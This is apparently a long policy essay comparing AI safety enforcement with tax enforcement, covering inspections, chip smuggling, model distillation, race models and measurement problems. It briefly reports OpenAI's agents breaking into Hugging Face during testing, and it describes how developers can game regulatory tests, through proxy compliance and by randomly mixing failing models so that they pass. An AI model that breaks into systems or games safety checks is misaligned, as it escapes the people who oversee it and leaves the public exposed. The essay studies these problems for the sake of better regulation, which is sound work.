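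Suppose that each of the nine larger providers releases six important models a year, and that each review takes three inspectors four weeks. The 54 reviews would take 648 inspector-weeks, or about two-fifths of what a 36-person unit can do in a year. The unit could use the remaining time to inspect some of the many smaller providers, chosen by risk and past conduct.

Inspecting every developer also means that none is unfairly singled out. A compliant developer still bears a small burden. If ten of its staff spent a month on each review, six reviews a year would cost the example company about $1.7 million, less than 0.01% of its annual revenue. The cost would be far higher if the company had to hold back each model until the review ended, so inspectors should work while it prepares the launch.

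Three inspectors can't repeat all of a developer's tests in four weeks, but they can deter faking by repeating a random sample. Suppose a developer's framework promises 20 tests and the inspectors rerun five, chosen at random and without warning. If a rerun always exposes a fake, a developer that faked one test has a 25% chance of getting caught, and one that faked three has a 60% chance. Even 25% is three times the 8.3% needed to deter a $50 million violation under the EU's maximum fine.

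## What can be done about developers outside the rule's reach?

Inspectors can't check every large developer because they have no authority over those outside the rule's reach, which are usually based in another country. Tax authorities have faced the same problem with out-of-state shops, foreign banks and multinationals, and have had some success with all three.

### Amazon's tax advantage

For years, an American in a state with an 8% sales tax paid $1,080 for a $1,000 laptop at a local shop, while a neighbour who ordered it from Amazon paid $1,000. A 1992 Supreme Court ruling let a state make a seller collect its sales tax only if the seller had a physical presence there, such as a shop or warehouse. The buyer still owed the tax but had to declare it personally, and hardly anyone did.

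In the early 2010s, as Amazon built more warehouses, one state after another made it collect sales tax at checkout. *Can Taxes Shape an Industry?* (Baugh, Ben-David and Park, 2018) compared households' purchases before and after the change and found that households in the affected states cut their Amazon purchases by 9.4%, or by 1.2% to 1.4% for each 1% that the tax added to the price. Purchases of expensive items fell much more. The evidence that rival retailers picked up the lost sales is weaker.

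The states succeeded because Amazon wanted to sell to their residents and had property within their borders. They also stopped relying on millions of buyers, who had no reason to report their purchases, and turned to one large company that could collect the tax automatically. Most of the early laws did not cover the independent merchants who sell through Amazon's site, so shoppers could still avoid the tax by buying from them.

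### Hidden bank accounts

Money in foreign banks was harder to tax because the banks had no reason to tell their customers' governments about it. The United States changed that for its own taxpayers by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Other countries then agreed on the Common Reporting Standard, which they began to apply in 2016. Under it, banks report foreigners' accounts to the local tax office, which sends the information to each customer's home country every year.

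Before these reforms, owners failed to report more than 90% of offshore financial wealth, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris. Exchanging bank data closed about 70% of the gap in Denmark, the first country where researchers could measure it. Denmark has a capable tax office, so other countries have probably gained less.

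People mostly kept their money offshore but stopped hiding it. Godar and Vergara (2026), in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency*, estimate that offshore wealth stayed at about 7% of the world's household financial wealth from 2001 to 2023. Switzerland's share of it has fallen since 2006, while the shares of Asian financial centres, the United Kingdom and the United States have grown. Some owners switched to assets that banks don't report. Parrinello estimates that about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, or $45 billion, went into British property.

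The United States receives data from foreign banks but gives much less in return, and American banks don't have to identify the people behind accounts held by companies. Latin Americans keep 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States. Data exchange could in principle cover 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but Godar and Vergara calculate that the figure falls to 44% if money in the United States stays largely secret.

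Joining the system isn't enough without strict enforcement. Parrinello cites a study that found people brought home up to 73% more money from havens that enforced the standard strictly, but no more than before from havens that didn't. One Isle of Man bank did not itself report 81% of the wealth of customers from participating countries, because the rules let it leave the reporting to smaller firms, some of which the customers controlled.

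### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax deals with countries that refuse to join. Suppose a multinational earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. The agreed minimum is 15%, so, ignoring some deductions, the company owes another $10 million. The low-tax country has the first right to collect it, then the multinational's home country, then other participating countries where the company operates. The company pays $15 million in total whichever government collects, so the low rate no longer attracts profits.

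A government that does not adopt the tax therefore gives up revenue without helping its companies. Clausing (2026), in *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, calls this a strong incentive for holdouts to join. By the end of 2025 the rules were about to cover more than 90% of multinational income, although the United States had not joined.

The United States then used its economic power to get an exemption. Congress drafted a "revenge tax" on investors from countries that applied the last step to American companies, and dropped it in June 2025 after France and Germany conceded. In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed to exempt corporate groups whose home country has an acceptable minimum tax of its own. The United States is the only country that qualifies so far, though the OECD's announcement, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax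 package*, does not name it.

The American minimum tax is weaker than the international rules because it is based on a company's average rate across the world. If a company earns $100 million in a haven that charges nothing and $100 million in a country that charges 28%, its average rate is 14%, which meets the American minimum, so it owes nothing more. The international rules apply the minimum to each country separately and would collect $15 million on the haven profits. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) describes this as a competitive advantage for American companies.

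Still, most of the system survived. Bruegel counts 46 places that collect the missing tax on profits earned within their own borders, including most low-tax countries, and American companies must pay there like other companies. The tax raised $90 billion to $124 billion in 2024, its first year, with little sign of lost jobs or investment, Leigh Thomas reported for Reuters.

That was before the American exemption. The OECD now expects $91 billion to $155 billion a year, down from an earlier forecast of $155 billion to $192 billion, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). EY reported that an OECD official attributed the drop to another part of the January deal, which allows more tax breaks. The exemption may do more damage later if other countries decide their own companies need one too.

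### Selling into a regulated market

The EU's AI rules work like the Amazon tax because they apply to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, which gives the regulator someone to contact.

Market access gives the regulator more influence over developers that sell more in Europe. A foreign developer with $1 billion in revenue, 5% of it from Europe, and a 50% margin earns $25 million a year there. It will leave if the rules cost it more than that. The example company, which earns a quarter of its $20 billion revenue in Europe, would give up $2.5 billion a year by leaving, at the same margin. Market access is most effective against large international companies, which are mostly American, and least effective against a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home.

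A developer that leaves Europe can't take European customers from companies that comply. This protects compliant developers better than it protects the public, because AI risks cross borders. A sales tax only has to cover what a state's own residents buy. But a developer could sell a model with safeguards in Europe and one without them elsewhere, and someone in a third country could use the second model to design a weapon that kills Europeans.

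Downloadable models are even harder to control. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, even if the developer has stopped selling in their country. Users can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

A regulator can still put pressure on websites that host a banned model, cloud companies that run it and businesses that build products on it. That would stop most banks and hospitals, the customers compliant developers most want to keep, from using it. The law also applies to a criminal who has already downloaded the model, but nobody can see the violation.

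### Controlling the chips

A government may be able to restrict a foreign developer's supplies even when it can't control the developer's products. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

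Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, about a third of the country's total. There is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI also estimates that the amount tripled between 2024 and 2025.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Publicly alleged cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed these are about a quarter of all smuggled chips, with anything from 10% to 80% plausible, based partly on research into how much tax evasion gets caught. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and the volumes they sell, was similar.

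Another check is to compare two countries' trade records, as a tax office compares a buyer's VAT invoices with a seller's. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap suggests that smugglers moved more than $3 billion of chips along that route.

American prosecutors also allege that one smuggling group showed auditors dummy servers after sending the real ones to China, and used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In November the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an export licence unless the buyer is headquartered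 in the United States.

Among chip dealers, defectors profit at the expense of companies that comply. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a dealer who diverts $100 million of them can make $50 million before expenses, while an honest dealer turns the order away. If one smuggler in four has to pay a penalty, it must exceed $200 million to make such deals unprofitable on average. Prison sentences add to the deterrent, though at least one accused smuggler remains at large in Taiwan.

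Among AI developers, export controls on chips burden those outside the rule's reach. A Chinese developer that pays double what an American one pays for chips is at a disadvantage. But the controls don't reward safety, because a careful Chinese developer has no easier access to chips than a careless one. A government could instead grant export licences to buyers that accept outside testing, which would give some of these developers a reason to comply.

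Chinese developers also have legal ways around the controls. Epoch AI notes that they can generally rent computing power in data centres outside China. They can buy Chinese chips too, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that in 2025 these were too few, too defective and too scattered among companies for training at the largest scale.

### Copying a compliant developer's work

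An outsider can also copy the results of research that a compliant developer paid for. In distillation, a company asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude on an industrial scale.

*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a contest between an established developer and a copier. The copier trains on answers from the developer's model and pays the normal price for each one. Each additional answer improves the copy by less than the last, and the copy never quite matches the original. Users differ in how much they value quality, *s*. Each user chooses the model with the higher *s* × quality − price, or neither if both are negative.

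Suppose *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the original has quality 10 and costs 5. With no rival, everyone with *s* above 0.5 buys it. If a copy of quality 5 appears and the original's price stays the same, the copier earns the most by charging 1.25. Users with *s* above 0.75 stay with the original, those between 0.25 and 0.75 choose the copy, and the rest buy nothing. The original's share of all users falls from 50% to 25%.

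In this example, the copy raises users' total benefit by 25%, because some get a cheaper model and others can afford one for the first time. Sen and colleagues find that a large enough penalty always stops copying if the chance of detection rises with the amount copied. The established developer can then charge monopoly prices again, so users pay more.

If nobody can reliably detect copying, the developer can release a smaller, cheaper version of its own model to compete with the copy. This keeps prices lower for users, but it is profitable only if the developer can build and run the smaller model at low cost. Detection is difficult in practice. Developers can hide a statistical watermark in their models' answers, but researchers have shown how a copier can remove it.

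The model assumes the copier pays its penalty. A Chinese company with no assets in the United States could ignore an American fine, so the realistic penalties are closing its accounts, banning its products or refusing it chips. Copiers can open new accounts through intermediaries, much as chip smugglers use front companies.

Copying also weakens safety rules. A copier can train on a model's useful answers and leave out its refusals, ignoring the safety duties and avoiding much of the original developer's research cost. A copier that depends on the original can't overtake it, though, so copying alone can shrink a compliant developer's lead but not reverse it.

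### Would national rules hand China the lead?

Many American politicians and companies argue that safety rules would let China win the AI race. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the ban did not become law. Its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030."

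Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a technical lead lasts, that rules slow developers down significantly, and that getting ahead without rules makes a country safer. He rejects all three. In his view, each country's attempt to get ahead leaves every country more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that nobody can control.

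On the size of the lead, Abiri cites a 2025 report in which the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a public ranking shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Scores on that ranking are weak evidence of who is ahead on the hardest tasks. Amodei's more recent estimate also suggests a short lead, rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

A short lead over Chinese developers supports both sides of the debate. It means that deregulation can't produce a lasting advantage, as Abiri argues, but also that a small delay uses up a larger share of the lead, and recurring delays add up. If a rule delayed three models a year by two weeks each, and Chinese developers kept up their own pace, a nine-month lead would last about six and a half years.

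California's law imposes no waiting period. A law that forced developers to stop training until they had proved a model safe could delay them by months, and the argument about China would be much stronger against such a law.

Looser rules also wouldn't stop smuggling or copying, which have helped Chinese developers catch up. Some safety rules would help protect the lead, such as the EU's requirement that developers of the most capable models guard them against theft. Abiri argues that good rules even speed up innovation, citing a review of research that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is a good reason to doubt that rules are ruinous, but it doesn't show that they speed up innovation.

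Chinese developers face their own rules, some of them stricter than California's. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required many companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions.

China's AI rules are mainly about political content, personal data and illegal material. They exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they do little to restrain dangerous internal testing. A Chinese developer that sells at home therefore has compliance costs, but little of that spending goes to the work that SB 53 and the EU rules are meant to encourage.

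### What an international limit would require

The surest way to reach developers outside the rule's reach is an agreement that their own governments enforce. In the example above, governments could calculate the missing tax because they had agreed on a 15% rate and could read the company's accounts. Nobody can calculate how much safety a model lacks, so proposals for verified limits are mostly based on computing power.

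In 2023 researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that its training records explained the snapshots. The sample could be small, since if a secret training run used 1% of a country's chips, checking 230 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the chips it used.

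Inspections work only if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit's plan also tracks chip sales. Smuggling has made chips much harder to locate in China. About 100,000 H100s are enough to train a model above the states' threshold, and Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the smuggled total differ by 1.3 million. Governments would first have to find those chips, and China would have to let foreign inspectors look for them. The United States would have to admit inspectors too, although its companies fear that their models would be stolen.

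Trade pressure could push a country that refused an agreement to join it. Members could bar models from countries without equivalent rules, or require those models to pass local tests before sale. They could also accept tests from any country with equivalent rules, so developers in a holdout country would want their government to join to spare them a second set of tests.

The minimum tax shows how hard this would be against the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. European governments gave up the right to tax American companies' undertaxed profits under threat of the revenge tax, which Congress had not passed. Bruegel expects Washington to combine its complaints about digital taxes with those about Europe's other digital rules. If Europe tried to ban an American model over safety, it would probably face a similar threat. Local top-up taxes survived because each country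 collects them only on profits earned within its borders. Safety duties on models sold locally have the best chance of surviving for the same reason.

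## Where does the comparison with tax fail?

Amazon's sales-tax advantage ended in each state once that state made it collect the tax. An AI developer that skips safety work may keep its advantage long after a regulator catches it, because it can use its better model to build the next one. Tax and AI safety also differ in the harm violations do, how easily an inspector can measure compliance, how many companies there are to watch, and what those companies get in return for complying. Some of these differences make defection more profitable than the tax research suggests, and others make it less profitable.

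### A lead that lasts

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates the engineering side of AI research and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Better AI speeds up research, so by the end the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, and AI reaches the halfway point only in month 15.

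In one imagined scenario, a rival stays two months behind the leader throughout. The leader has covered about 3% of the distance when the rival starts, and the rival has covered only about 60% when the leader finishes. If this scenario is roughly right, a month saved by skipping a test could be worth far more than a month of extra sales.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, and much later work follows it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses its own safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1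 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, itself included, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. If that team wins, which happens one time in *n*, the cut also raises the chance of a disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*e* × *n*). If µ/(*e* × *n*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

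The table gives the chance of disaster when µ = 1, which means that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. The risk falls if skill matters more than the speed gained by cutting corners. For two fully hostile teams that know only their own capabilities, raising µ, the importance of skill relative to that speed, from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 67% to 33%.

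The most capable team wins in every case, as it would have if all the teams had been careful. So no team gains by cutting corners, much as equal tax avoidance leaves relative sales unchanged.

A law that binds only some teams changes who wins. Suppose two fully hostile teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and a law forces one of them to take every precaution. The other team then does best with a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5 without the law, because it can skip fewer precautions and still beat a slower rival. The defector profits, winning two-thirds of the time instead of half, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%.

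The result changes if the unbound team ignores the danger and takes no precautions. It then always beats a team bound by the law, and disaster is certain. Without the law, the other team would cut its own safety to a third and sometimes win, and the total risk of disaster would be 93%. In this model, a defector gains from the law whether it is cautious or reckless, but the law makes the public worse off only if the defector is reckless.

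### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Teams in the Armstrong model are safest when nobody knows who is ahead, which seems to count against laws that make developers publish what their models can do. But those teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can react to each other. Each develops its technology until it decides to stop for good, and further development raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and trusts it to act rationally, neither goes beyond a definite point. If the news travels too slowly or trust is low, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

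Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

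News that a rival has slowed down is therefore more useful than news that it is ahead. California requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from their internal models to the state, but these summaries do little to build this kind of trust because rivals don't see them.

One developer's restraint can still influence the others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. They may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed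 over safety*. A legal duty is more credible than a promise the company can withdraw, so a law that burdens a compliant developer may also help it by slowing its rivals.

Gan finds that rivals slow down only partially. In the main scenario, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on research extends the race to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, with no limit on speed, cuts the chance only to 54%. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition to match, so the differences between policies are more informative than the absolute figures. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September provides for safety audits but has no penalties or limit on speed.

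People in a simplified laboratory race also reacted to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that carried a growing risk of loss. Their opponents' choices and the fear of falling behind helped drive unsafe choices, so personal taste for risk did not fully explain them. A company with lawyers and a board might behave differently.

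*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual assumption that racing is a developer's best choice whatever its rivals do. It argues that people may overestimate the prize for arriving first and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If the prize is small, cutting corners gains a developer a temporary margin, as it does in tax.

### Why compensating careful developers can backfire

A government could offer careful developers cheap computing power to offset the cost of the rules. That might be enough in an ordinary market, but in a race the subsidy changes how the rivals behave.

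*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, which harms all of them. If a developer spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, its performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

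When developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer if θ is above α/β and less safe if it is below. θ measures how quickly the safety problem grows with capability. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and cheaper chips let a developer double both kinds of spending. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). A developer that was 90% safe becomes 86% safe if θ is 2, and 91% safe if θ is 0.5.

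In Jensen and colleagues' model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, as the rivals cut corners to keep up. Subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove them. The model has a fixed prize and no new entrants.

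Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, suggests that a discount for passing a safety audit would probably work much better than a general price change. Tying the discount to the audit would also stop a company from getting it just for having a careful reputation.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

Under a value added tax, the total tax on a loaf of bread is the same however the mill and the bakery divide the payment. The total amount of safety work on an AI model isn't fixed in this way. Often one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for, say, hospitals, and each can leave the safety work to the other.

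Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that invests first and a specialist that then improves the AI model and sells it. In their basic example, each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, which the companies split equally, and adding *x* units costs a company *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 units, so the product's safety is 0.5.

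Now suppose a law makes the specialist responsible for reaching a minimum safety level of 0.4, below the product's current 0.5. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.4 alone. The developer's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, for a net gain of 0.0125. The specialist does only what the law requires, so the product's safety falls to 0.4.

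A stronger rule covering both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit from safety rises from 0.19 to 0.25. They couldn't reach this outcome through an informal agreement, because either could earn more by quietly contributing less.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of similar cases, some weak rule on the specialist alone reduces safety. They assume penalties strict enough that everybody obeys, so the fall in safety comes from a lawful response to a badly placed rule. The model has only one developer and one specialist, and competition between several specialists could change the result.

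The American state laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models avoid this problem because they place duties on the developer. The result is a stronger warning against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, especially if lawmakers set the minimum standard at what companies already do.

### Nobody can refund a catastrophe

A tax office that discovers hidden income five years late can collect the tax with interest and be no worse off, but a regulator has no comparable remedy if it discovers a skipped test after a model has helped someone release a virus. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that investors normally wait when a project is very uncertain, and that the most they can lose is the money they put in. In a race to AGI, a failure can do far more damage than the loss of the investment.

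Suppose skipping a safeguard adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is at most $200 million, even if every disaster led to the confiscation of the whole company. It would therefore gain from skipping any safeguard that cost more than $200 million. Punishment after the event is too weak by a factor of 50 here, so the regulator has to check for safeguards before the danger arises.

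Such checks are expensive if they delay a release. A 30-day delay costs the example company, which has $20 billion in revenue, about $41 million in profit. Counting only that cost, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least one in 24,000. For a $1 billion disaster, California's threshold for a catastrophe, the reduction would have to be at least four percentage points. Compulsory waiting periods therefore make sense only for the most dangerous models.

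A check at release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before the more capable of the two models involved was on sale. Gan separates the danger of having an AI model in use from the danger of training a stronger one, and assumes that each accounts for half of the total. On that assumption, a regulator that looked only at finished models would miss half the danger.

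Checks before release remove most of an evader's advantage, because a developer can't profit from a model it isn't allowed to sell. But they also delay honest developers, which gives developers outside the rule's reach a bigger head start. The tax office avoids this kind of delay by letting people file first and auditing them later.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

Lawyers argue over how much tax a multinational owes, but the amount is calculated under rules the government wrote. No comparable formula gives the right amount of safety, and developers often write the standard they must meet. OpenAI and its critics could therefore disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards without either side lying.

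A company can also meet the visible standard without making its product much safer. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) calls this proxy compliance. In the paper's model, an AI supplier chooses how open to be with inspectors and how much to reduce the risk of harm. Customers require a minimum level of openness, perhaps a set of documents and test results. The supplier provides exactly that much, because more openness would cost money and make a penalty more likely.

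In the paper's worked example, the product has a 60% chance of causing harm if the supplier does nothing, and the best outcome for society is to remove that risk entirely. When customers find it very hard to switch suppliers, the supplier reduces the risk only to 37%. Easier switching brings it down to 27%. Adding strong independent audits removes it entirely, and in this example would do so even if switching stayed hard.

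A supplier pays about seven times as much to remove the whole risk as to reduce it to 37%, yet it would publish equally good paperwork either way. The numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one supplier, so it can't show how many customers a careful supplier would lose. Burnat and Davidson also warn that an audit can become a ritual if the auditor lacks independence or access.

Clever suppliers can also get around direct tests of the model, though such tests seem a better answer. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) prove that a regulator that sees only a model's outputs can keep out every failing provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing models also counts as failing.

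Suppose the law allows a model to give dangerous answers at most 10% of the time on each of two tests, biology and hacking. One model gives dangerous answers 15% of the time on biology and never on hacking. Another has the opposite results. Each model breaks the rule on its own, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random scores 7.5% on both tests and passes. The provider has not improved either model, and a criminal who asked several times would soon reach the model that is weak on their subject.

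The regulator could close this gap by limiting the sum of the two rates to 10%, because the mixture's rates add up to 15%. But that limit would also exclude an honest provider whose model scored 8% on each test and met the original rule.

Chance adds further errors. Suppose the limit is 1% and the regulator passes any model with at most three dangerous answers in 300 attempts. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about 7% of the time. The regulator can require the provider to prove that its model complies, but the provider would need 299 attempts without a dangerous answer to show with 95% confidence that the model's rate was below 1%.

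Singh and colleagues suggest charging providers an entry fee that they can earn back only with good evidence, a more flexible version of the deposit described for AI releases. They tested it on two image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. One tended to rely on the background because most water birds in the training pictures were on water. With a fee of 15, a provider never earned back the fee with that classifier, but received the maximum payment of 250 with the other, which relied less on the background. Unlike bird classification, a developer's judgement about whether a model could escape control has no clear right answer.

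These measurement problems all favour defectors, because they make violations harder to prove and expose careful companies to penalties for honest mistakes or bad luck.

### Too few companies for statistics

Denmark could measure tax evasion because it had tens of thousands of taxpayers to audit at random. A regulator can inspect every frontier developer, but there are too few of them to support much statistical inference. If it found serious violations at two out of nine, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate would run from 3% to 60%. If violations later fell, it could not reliably tell whether the cause was a new penalty or a change at one company, such as a new chief executive.

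The average compliance rate also matters less when one company can do most of the damage. A country in which 85% of taxpayers are honest still collects most of its tax. Suppose eight developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster without a rule and a 0.1% chance if they comply. If they all comply, the total risk is about 0.8%. If one defects, it is about 1.7%, and that company accounts for more than half of it. Without the rule, the risk would be nearly 8%, so the rule still helps a lot, but enforcement has to reach even the last defector, which tax enforcement doesn't need to do.

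*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries. Few of them could train a frontier model, but more will be able to if costs keep falling.

### What a developer gets back

A taxpayer in a country of 50 million people gets back almost nothing from their own payment, but an AI developer that pays for safety keeps more of the benefit, because it avoids accidents of its own and may win customers. In Gan's model, each of three labs bears about a third of the losses that its own added danger causes the industry. Each lab therefore has some reason to be careful even without enforcement, though the model leaves out losses to everyone outside the industry.

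The commercial reward for safety depends on who is buying. CNAS (2026) expects companies and governments to be more cautious customers than consumers. It also warns that developers may increasingly use their best models internally, where governments would find the risks hard to manage. Internal models have no customers to reward their safety, so the commercial incentive could weaken just as models become more dangerous.

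This difference counts against the claim that defectors profit, but mainly for everyday failures such as deception or data leaks. For a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt strangers, a developer's position is much closer to a taxpayer's.

### Is the comparison still useful?

The comparison with tax misjudges the gain, the harm and the standard, so the figures from tax studies can't be applied to AI. The studies can't show how much market share a careless AI developer would win, and their results on random audits don't transfer to nine companies. Collecting what is owed years later works well enough for money but is a poor model for preventing disasters.

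Becker's calculation still applies despite these differences, but the race makes the necessary penalty larger. If a lasting lead is worth $1 billion to the example company instead of $50 million, the EU's maximum fine of $600 million can't deter the violation even if detection is certain. A ban from the European market, which earns the company about $2.5 billion a year in profit, would cancel the gain in about five months. If the regulator caught only one violation in four, the ban would have to last about 20 months.

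The research on third-party reporting also applies, but only to facts that someone else knows, such as a skipped test or a large training run. Nobody can report the adequacy of a developer's precautions in the same way.

Lawmakers can make safety duties more like tax by writing them so that outsiders can check compliance. "Run these 20 tests before release and keep the records" is easier to enforce than "test adequately". Inspectors would still have to catch badly run tests, and experts would have to replace the tests as models changed.
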